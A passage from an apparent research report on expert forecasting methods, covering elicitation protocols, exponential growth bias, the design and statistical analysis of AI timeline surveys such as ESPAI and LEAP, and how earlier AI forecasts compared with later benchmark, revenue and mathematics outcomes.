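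IDEA's recommended method averages the experts' low values, best estimates and high values separately, which can make this worse by dropping a minority's early dates from the pooled range. Cooke and colleagues call this kind of averaging "a very common and rather severe mistake". *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence mixed and accepts averaging as a simple option, but also describes how to pool whole distributions. Pooling distributions is safer for a technology that might arrive early or late for different reasons.

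### Training, teams and base rates

The Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament, trained some of its volunteers in probability and put some in teams. It also identified the top 1–2% as superforecasters, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster*. Part of the training covered base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. To estimate the chance that a ceasefire will last six months, for example, a forecaster starts with the share of past ceasefires that lasted that long, then adjusts for how this one differs. This is meant to keep forecasters from overreacting to the details of a case.

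A table on the blog Entropic Thoughts gives Brier scores for forecasts about a month ahead, on the scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25. Untrained individuals scored 0.21, trained individuals 0.19, teams 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08. The project chose the superforecasters for their earlier accuracy, so their score reflects selection as well as method.

The table also divides the gains between better information, less bias and less noise (random scatter in the forecasts). Training reduced noise but had almost no effect on bias. Only about 0.02 of the 0.13 difference between untrained individuals and superforecasters came from reduced bias. These methods made forecasts more consistent but did much less to correct a shared lean in one direction, which is the error that critics of expert consensus complain about.

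The tournament could hardly have tested forecasts of jumps. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and that the organisers picked questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. They would not have included an event with a 2% chance of happening within twenty years.

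Frequent updating has a similar limit. Tournament participants could revise their forecasts as news arrived, and much of the news about a six-month question arrives before it closes. A planner who needs a date twenty years ahead has to act on the first forecast. Updating could still help experts in a repeated survey recognise a trend break sooner, but the second wind survey shows that it doesn't guarantee this.

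*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes a method called Human Forest, in which forecasters search historical databases, define their own class of similar cases and see its base rate. Their forecasts were more accurate than a statistical model's. But a base rate summarizes the past, so it can anchor forecasters to the old trend when that trend breaks. Giving more weight to past development times would have made forecasts of the Covid-19 vaccine worse, though the same approach would have helped RAND's panel with fusion power.

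A forecaster can reduce this problem by using one base rate for the usual pace of change and another for how often that pace breaks. Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 2% a year, and the record of similar technologies suggests a 20% chance that the decline will speed up to 8% a year from now on. In ten years, a cost of 100 would fall to 82 at the old rate or 43 at the new one. The median forecast is still 82, but the low end of an 80% range is now 43. The second base rate widens the range to include a possible break, but it doesn't help predict whether this technology will have one.

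The Penn Gazette's *Getting It Righter* reports a more impressive forecast. On 17 March 2020, when fewer than ten thousand Covid-19 deaths had been recorded worldwide, superforecasters gave answers that implied a median of about 2.5 million deaths by the end of March 2021. The actual toll was 2.8 million, so the forecast was only 11% too low. This is one forecast, chosen by the company that sells the superforecasters' services, and the pandemic had already begun when they made it. It still suggests that skilled forecasters can project exponential growth and judge roughly when it will slow, though superforecasters later underestimated progress in AI.

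### Correcting the growth pattern in the laboratory

Exponential growth bias has simpler remedies, but researchers have tested them mainly on people solving set problems about epidemics. One remedy is to state growth as a doubling time. In Schonger and Sele's experiment (*Intuition and exponential growth*), 65% of participants who saw a growth rate of 9% a day gave too low an answer, compared with 41% of those who saw the equivalent doubling time. The median answer in the doubling-time group was 15,000 cases, a little above the correct figure of about 13,000.

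*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compared two ways of asking participants to judge the benefit of slowing an epidemic. Those who estimated the number of cases avoided drastically underestimated the benefit, while the median estimate of the time gained was about right. Growth from 970 cases to a million takes about 30 days at 26% a day and about 80 days at 9%, so the slower rate gains about 50 days and avoids nearly a million cases by day 30. The time gained is easier to estimate because it is a number of ordinary size. If this carries over to technology, experts should do better when asked in what year a quantity will reach a given level than when asked what level it will reach by a given year.

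Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it in Schonger and Sele's study. More than 80% of the participants who estimated case numbers expected other people to underestimate them, yet these participants still made the same error themselves. A more specific instruction can reduce the error. In their coronavirus study of March 2020, Lammers and colleagues found that instructing people to avoid the bias raised their estimates of the virus's growth. A practical way to give such an instruction is to have people write out the steps. Someone who starts at 100 cases that double every three days, and writes 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200, is unlikely to guess too low for day 15.

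Plotting exponential growth on a logarithmic scale should help for a similar reason. The growth then appears as a straight line, and participants in Ciccione and colleagues' experiment extended straight lines accurately. But this is an inference from how people read lines, which is much weaker evidence than a test with experts forecasting a real technology.

Energy researchers have yet to run such a test. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, suggest showing experts possible nonlinear relationships between time, experience and technological change before asking for their estimates, but list this as future research. They also suggest asking each specialist only about what that person knows best. For instance, a chemist would estimate how much energy a carbon capture material needs, and an engineering model would turn that into a cost,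 so the chemist would not have to do any compounding.

These remedies help only if the forecaster's assumed growth rate is right. If growth is about to slow, an expert who has learned to extend the exponential curve will overshoot, as a forecaster of nuclear power would have done in the 1970s.

### Briefings on policy and markets

Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan (2021) designed a hybrid procedure for technology forecasts. They observe that the true cost or performance of a technology too often falls outside the experts' ranges. Engineers know the device but may give little thought to subsidies, public opposition or financing. The procedure therefore alternates between technical specialists and people who understand public policy and how technologies spread, and combines their judgments.

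The idea fits the errors in energy forecasts. In 2015, someone who knew that competitive auctions were spreading could have warned the wind experts that developers would soon face pressure to lower their prices.

The evidence so far is a pilot study of one part of the procedure. Forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. People who tend to be overconfident should give wider ranges, but they can do so without understanding the question any better. We can conclude that the briefings helped only if the wider ranges contain the outcome about as often as they should and are still narrow enough to be useful for planning.

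### Whether any design anticipates jumps

Nobody has shown that any of these designs helps experts anticipate jumps. The designs that succeeded on real outcomes were tested on existing conditions or on events less than about a year away, and the laboratory experiments used smooth growth. Wider ranges will include more jumps, but they don't show which technology will jump.

Showing that a panel can predict large jumps would take a very large study. If jumps worth a century of progress occur at a rate of one per thousand trends per year, a panel that followed 100 technologies for twenty years would see about two. An easier study would ask about jumps worth ten years of progress and about trend breaks, which are both more common, and would score every probability, including those for technologies where nothing happened. Until someone runs such a study, planners have more reason to use these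 ways of asking experts for better growth forecasts and ranges that better reflect uncertainty than for warnings of a jump.

| Design | How researchers tested it | Wrong growth pattern | Narrow range | Missed jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling whole distributions equally | Real values, 49 studies | No direct effect | Helps, by keeping disagreement in the range | Keeps a minority's warning, but can't create one |
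| Cooke's performance weights | Real values, 49 studies, and one tournament | Helps only if the test questions involve growth | Favours calibrated experts, but narrows the pooled range | Not shown |
| IDEA protocol | Real outcomes, within about a year | Can expose a mistaken assumption | Mixed, since ranges narrow after discussion | Not shown |
| Tournament training and teams | Real outcomes, within about a year | Not shown | Reduces noise more than bias | Not shown, and the question rules excluded most |
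| Four-step question | Experts' ranges | No effect expected | Reduced overconfidence | Not shown |
| Extremes before best estimate | Laboratory | No effect expected | No effect on calibration | Not shown |
| Doubling times or time gained | Laboratory | Reduced underestimation | Not tested | No effect expected |
| Briefings on policy and markets | Pilot, not scored on outcomes | Could reveal reasons for a change of pace | Widened ranges | Not shown |

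## How surveys of AI researchers ask about timelines

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first well-known surveys of AI timelines in 2012 and 2013. They collected 170 replies from conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited authors. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. But some respondents came from conferences devoted to human-level AI, so they may have been unusually optimistic about it.

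AI Impacts avoids that problem in its survey, ESPAI, by inviting everyone who has recently published at leading AI venues. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### Who answers

In 2023 the organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five major conferences or in one journal, about 20,000 researchers in all, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2022 survey had covered only two of the conferences, but researchers from the added venues gave similar answers. The organisers offered $50, sent several reminders and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. About 15% (2,778 people) responded.

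With a response rate that low, respondents could differ from non-respondents, so the organisers looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't answered. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

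A representative sample of AI researchers may still forecast poorly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, that the respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

### Two names for nearly the same event

ESPAI has two questions about human-level AI. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about full automation of labor, which is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption.

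In every survey round that Grace and colleagues compare, the forecast dates for when machines will be able to do every task and every occupation are more than sixty years apart. The dates should be close together, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap |
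|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap comes from the questions and not from differences between the researchers who answered them. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation.

One difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap. Tom Adamczewski (2024) calculated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the 2023 answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but only a 20% chance of full automation by 2051. If the assumption alone explained the gap, respondents would have to think there was at least a 60% chance that war, regulation or some other shock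 would hold AI back past 2051.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate, and perhaps estimated that its automation is a century away, could easily anchor on that date.

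In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest two ways respondents may have misread the questions. Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, and others may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

It is unclear whether the later date is the biased one. People tend to overestimate the chance that every one of several things will happen, as in Tversky and Kahneman's marble bets. The question about "every task" is an extreme case, and thinking about particular jobs may have corrected some of that optimism. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that the two dates together imply a strange world, in which machines can do everything better than people, including AI research, and yet several generations pass before the last occupation becomes automatable.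 He suspects that respondents chose not to think very hard about it.

The changes between rounds also suggest that the answers are unsettled. The date for full automation moved 28 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Some of the second shift was a response to news, since ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but a firm estimate would not have moved that far in a year.

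### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The organisers also vary how respondents express their uncertainty. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimate the chance that it will happen within three stated periods, which are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI.

In 2023, people who named years gave earlier forecasts for HLMI than people who gave probabilities. The first group's median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The second group's median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

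After pooling, the date for even odds was 2040 among respondents who named years and 2057 among those who gave probabilities, a difference of 17 years. The wording of the question shifted the date more than the year of rapid AI progress between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which shifted it by 13 years. The wording effect was in the same direction in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Part of the reason may be that asking for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving assumes that it will arrive. Respondents who doubt this can answer 0% when asked for a probability, but they have no natural answer when asked for a year. Some seem to have entered enormous numbers instead, since the mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of full automation was about 780,000 years.

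Nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047 combines the differing answers of two groups, neither of which gave that date. The wording also matters when comparing surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked for years, so their date of 2040 is best compared with the 2040 from ESPAI respondents who were also asked for years. The dates are the same, but ESPAI's milestone, HLMI, is much harder than Müller and Bostrom's, which was doing most jobs as well as a typical person.

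### From three points to one curve

Each respondent gives only three points, so the organisers have to fill in the rest of the distribution. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail toward late dates. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the organisers choose the gamma curve F that makes

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

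as small as possible. They then take the arithmetic mean of all the respondents' curves at every date. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%. That isn't the same as the year by which half of researchers expect HLMI. If half the respondents were certain that it would arrive by 2047 and the other half were certain that it wouldn't, the pooled probability for 2047 would also be 50%.

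A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so the method can't represent a respondent who sees a real chance that HLMI will never come.

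### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data. He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, took the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, and combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
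| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, and the published figure is 2116.)

A minority of the curves fit badly, but their errors mostly disappeared in the average. Adamczewski also tried several other families of curves, which changed the pooled result little.

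Whether answers were pooled by mean or by median made a large difference to the early and late dates, but the 50% date was about the same either way when each question was analysed separately. For early years, a few high answers raise the mean above the median, and for late years, a few low answers pull it below, so the two pooled curves cross.

The move from 2047 to 2073 came almost entirely from combining the two questions, which makes 2073 a poor candidate for a corrected date. For 2080 and 2100, the answers on full automation cluster near 0% and near 100%, so few respondents hold a view close to the midpoint. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He argues for a single figure on practical grounds. Of the first 20 publications he found that cited the 2023 survey, seven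 reported a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh also gave the later date for full automation.

The range of individual opinion is the more useful part of the reanalysis for planners. A quarter of the respondents gave less than a 1% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automatable by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band around the pooled curve in earlier charts showed only how precisely the survey had estimated the average. It got thinner in 2023 because more people answered, not because they agreed more. Adamczewski recommends reporting two points, such as the 20% and 80% dates, and never the 50% date alone.

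### LEAP and its conditional date

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, recruits AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The panel is broader than ESPAI's sample, and many of its experts don't do AI research.

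The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers, from April and May 2026, to a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system can qualify even if running it costs up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

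The panelists first gave the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave the year, assuming it does arrive. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is therefore not when the panel thinks AGI becomes more likely than not. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives a rough unconditional probability.

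| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 by linear interpolation between the last two rows. This date is approximate because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the products. LEAP's 2050 isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's 2047, because only LEAP's date is conditional on arrival.

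The definitions also differ. LEAP's AGI doesn't require robots, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a person, while HLMI must do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. LEAP's AGI should therefore come first, perhaps by many years. Yet LEAP's date is later, even though its panelists answered more than two years after ESPAI's and had seen much more progress. The mix of experts and the way the question resolves may each explain some of this.

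### Resolution by later agreement

LEAP asks whether and when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is not strictly the same as asking when AGI will exist. The vote gives the forecast a definite outcome, which ESPAI's question lacks because nobody has said who would declare that HLMI had arrived. Holding a vote is also much easier than testing a system on 90% of the tasks in every office occupation, and the results of such a test would still be open to dispute.

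But panelists have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. Suppose a system meets the definition in 2047 and the panel takes three years to accept this. The correct forecast is then 2050, and a reader who takes that as the technology's arrival date will place it three years too late. A preference for the least dramatic answer, like the one Brysse and colleagues see in climate science, would make the delay longer. The panel could also vote too early if it accepted an impressive product that didn't yet meet the cost or task requirements.

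Today's forecasters also can't know who will vote. The panel may not exist in 2050, and if it does, most of its members will be people the institute has recruited since 2026. Any current members who remain will be judging their own forecasts, and those who predicted a late date may be slow to concede that they were wrong.

There is some doubt about what counts as AGI. A footnote to the phrase "AGI timelines" in the institute's announcement describes the first commercial system to outperform the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard of performance than the 90th-percentile professional in the main definition. If voters have different standards in mind, the date they settle on could be years away from the date when either standard, read strictly, is met.

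The institute also asks about whole scenarios, including one of "rapid AI progress". A scenario usually combines several developments, so a panelist who expects fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics may find that no option fits. The choice of scenarios can also anchor panelists' answers. If the slowest option already includes large advances, panelists may assume that reasonable people expect at least that much.

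If a vote decides which scenario came true, the organisers must also distinguish between the probability that a scenario wins and its share of the vote. Suppose a panelist is sure that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and 70% will choose something slower. The panelist should answer 30% if asked for the share that "rapid" will get, but 0% if asked for the probability that it will win. Reporting the 30% as a probability would greatly exaggerate that panelist's expectation of rapid progress.

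### Protections against anchoring

ESPAI's best protection is that it randomly gives respondents different wordings of a question. Readers can then see how much an arbitrary choice of wording changes the answers, though anchoring remains. The organisers also have test respondents think aloud while answering, which exposes misreadings before the survey starts. Müller and Bostrom's survey gave everyone the same wording, so nobody could tell how much the date it reported depended on the question.

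Other features of ESPAI may introduce anchors. Respondents who give probabilities see three periods chosen by the organisers, and the longest for HLMI is only 40 years. The invitation also links to earlier surveys, and the abstract of the 2016 paper is mostly about predicted dates. Anyone who followed that link before answering would have seen the previous consensus. AI Impacts checked whether the links might attract people worried about AI risk, which is a separate problem from anchoring.

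To check how respondents extrapolate, ESPAI asks them what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area has covered since they began working in it. An area that covered 20% of the distance in five years would need another twenty years at the same pace. For the median respondent in 2023, this calculation gave 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and 93 years from the one about full automation.

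The calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said it had been faster in the first. Allowing for acceleration would shorten the 19 years. The respondents' direct answers were therefore later than a straight-line extrapolation from their own experience, as one would expect if they had adjusted too little for growth. But the gap could also arise without such an error, because HLMI requires every area to reach human level. Its date depends on the slowest area and should be later than the date for a typical one.

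Respondents complete the survey alone in about 15 minutes, without discussing their reasons or revising their answers. The organisers don't weight the answers by respondents' past accuracy, and the $50 reward for finishing doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are right.

LEAP's main safeguard is that it repeats questions, which lets the institute see whether the same people change their minds. The first repeated question was about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Frequent updates are valuable when a field moves quickly. Todd (2026) found that most forecasts of the previous eighteen months had underestimated progress, in *Recent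 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Surveying the same panel repeatedly also has drawbacks. Panelists may remember their last answer and adjust too little from it. They can also read the group's published median between waves, which could make their answers converge without any new evidence, as happens when organisers show a panel its own median. ESPAI largely avoids this by inviting authors afresh each time, but changes in its dates then reflect both changes of mind and changes in who answered. Its record is also too short to test whether researchers revise their forecasts too slowly. From 2016 to 2023 it contains only two revisions for each milestone, both toward earlier dates for HLMI but in opposite directions for full automation.

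## AI forecasts compared with what happened

Most dates that AI researchers give for human-level AI are decades away. But the surveys that collected those dates also covered easier milestones, and other organisers have collected forecasts of test scores, revenue and public opinion. The target dates for many of these forecasts have now passed.

### The 2016 survey and its repeat

The 2016 survey of AI researchers included 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high school essay and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked how many had become feasible about five and a half years later. The respondents had expected about nine, and he judged that AI had publicly achieved ten. Their Brier score was 0.19. It would have been worse, at 0.26 or 0.27, if they had expected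 every task to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times as soon, so their forecasts showed no clear bias toward being too early or too late.

The score is unremarkable, because someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI achieved, would have scored 0.21. The respondents judged the overall pace well, but they were only slightly better at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first than someone who gave every task the same chance. Levermore thought AI had moved faster than the respondents expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

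Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates for the same tasks with the outcomes and found that six were too early and six too late. He did the same for the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions, and found that nine were too late and none too early.

That count exaggerates the change. The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no milestone could yet have been late. The forecast ranges are better evidence. Respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did, while well-calibrated forecasts for 32 tasks should have produced about three such surprises at most. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for things that had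 already happened. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected that in 2027.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the typical forecast date moved three years later. This habit would not have made the 2016 forecasts less accurate, because the tasks that sounded a few years away did arrive in about that time.

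The balanced result for 2016 also leaves out the milestones with distant dates, which were still pending in 2023. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. AI did it by 2026, so the two forecasts were about 40 and 11 years too late.

### Benchmarks and other indicators before 2023

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a broad exam, but too high for a test of robustness to doctored images.

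A larger set of forecasts, from the forecasting site Metaculus, showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by then. For each one, Prieto calculated how much of the forecast's probability lay below the outcome. These shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated.

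The average combined two opposite errors. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers in various subfields of AI. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that. Prieto questions whether all of these measures track AI progress, since some computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run physical simulations. Most questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so the tournament mainly covers an earlier period.

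### The 2022 tournament

In mid-2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and to answer shorter-term questions meant to measure their accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute reports the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and in a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

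The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

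If forecasters were unbiased, scores would sometimes be higher than they expected and sometimes lower. Here all three scores landed in roughly the top fifth of the superforecasters' probability distributions. If the three were independent, the chance of that would be under 1%. But a single advance in language models could raise all three, and if they always moved together, the chance would be about 20%. The Olympiad result is even weaker evidence of bias because the question was about the year of the first gold medal, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early.

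The same people expected too much from climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and experts' was 0.60 million. A general reluctance to predict change can't explain both these overestimates and the underestimates of AI progress.

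Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Each group's median forecast was much more accurate than its individual forecasts, but neither median beat the extended trend.

### A survey where the benchmarks went well

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them reached through social media and its newsletter. They expected fast progress, and half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. The results below come from an analysis published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

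| Question | Value when forecasters answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
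| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This survey is the fairest of the recent tests because every question resolved on the same date, regardless of the outcome. The benchmark forecasts were good overall. They were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low by 20 percentage points for Cybench and 13 for OSWorld, and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's new o3 model raised several of the starting scores, including those on FrontierMath (to 24%) and SWE-bench Verified (to 72%), which made forecasting easier for anyone who answered late.

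Forecasters expected more than three times as much public concern as there turned out to be, though Epoch AI suspects that many simply picked a round number. The revenue forecast was too low, at about half the outcome, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and remove roughly half the error in proportional terms. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year, which almost nobody foresaw.

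Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about equally accurate.

### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

The LEAP panel began collecting forecasts in mid-2025, and outcomes have already exceeded several of them. In October 2026, Todd, a panel member, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with later figures. The third measure in the table, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a given probability. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should succeed on 80% of software tasks that take an expert three hours.

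| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
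| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

A list of overtaken forecasts includes only those that were too low, because a forecast for December 2026 that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out to be too high. But the first two misses are hard to dismiss because they were so large. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they were nearly there in 2026.

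One new model almost reached the forecast time horizons before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed panelists between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best published time horizon was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

People who work on these measurements have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

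Time horizons have become difficult to measure. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some of the forecasts for the end of 2026 may therefore never be scored reliably.

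### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest miss on record is in mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 round, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Measured to the Riemann proof, the median respondent's forecast of about 30 years has a signed error of −28 years, so the wait was less than a tenth as long as forecast.

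Almost no one else predicted the advance either. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had assumed there was a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and work that needs new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the advance in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

One early arrival doesn't prove that a median was biased, because a respondent with a median of 2054 could still have given 2026 a small chance. The later proofs add less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because much the same methods produced them. Still, the panel consisted of AI researchers forecasting their own field less than two years before the event.

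### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

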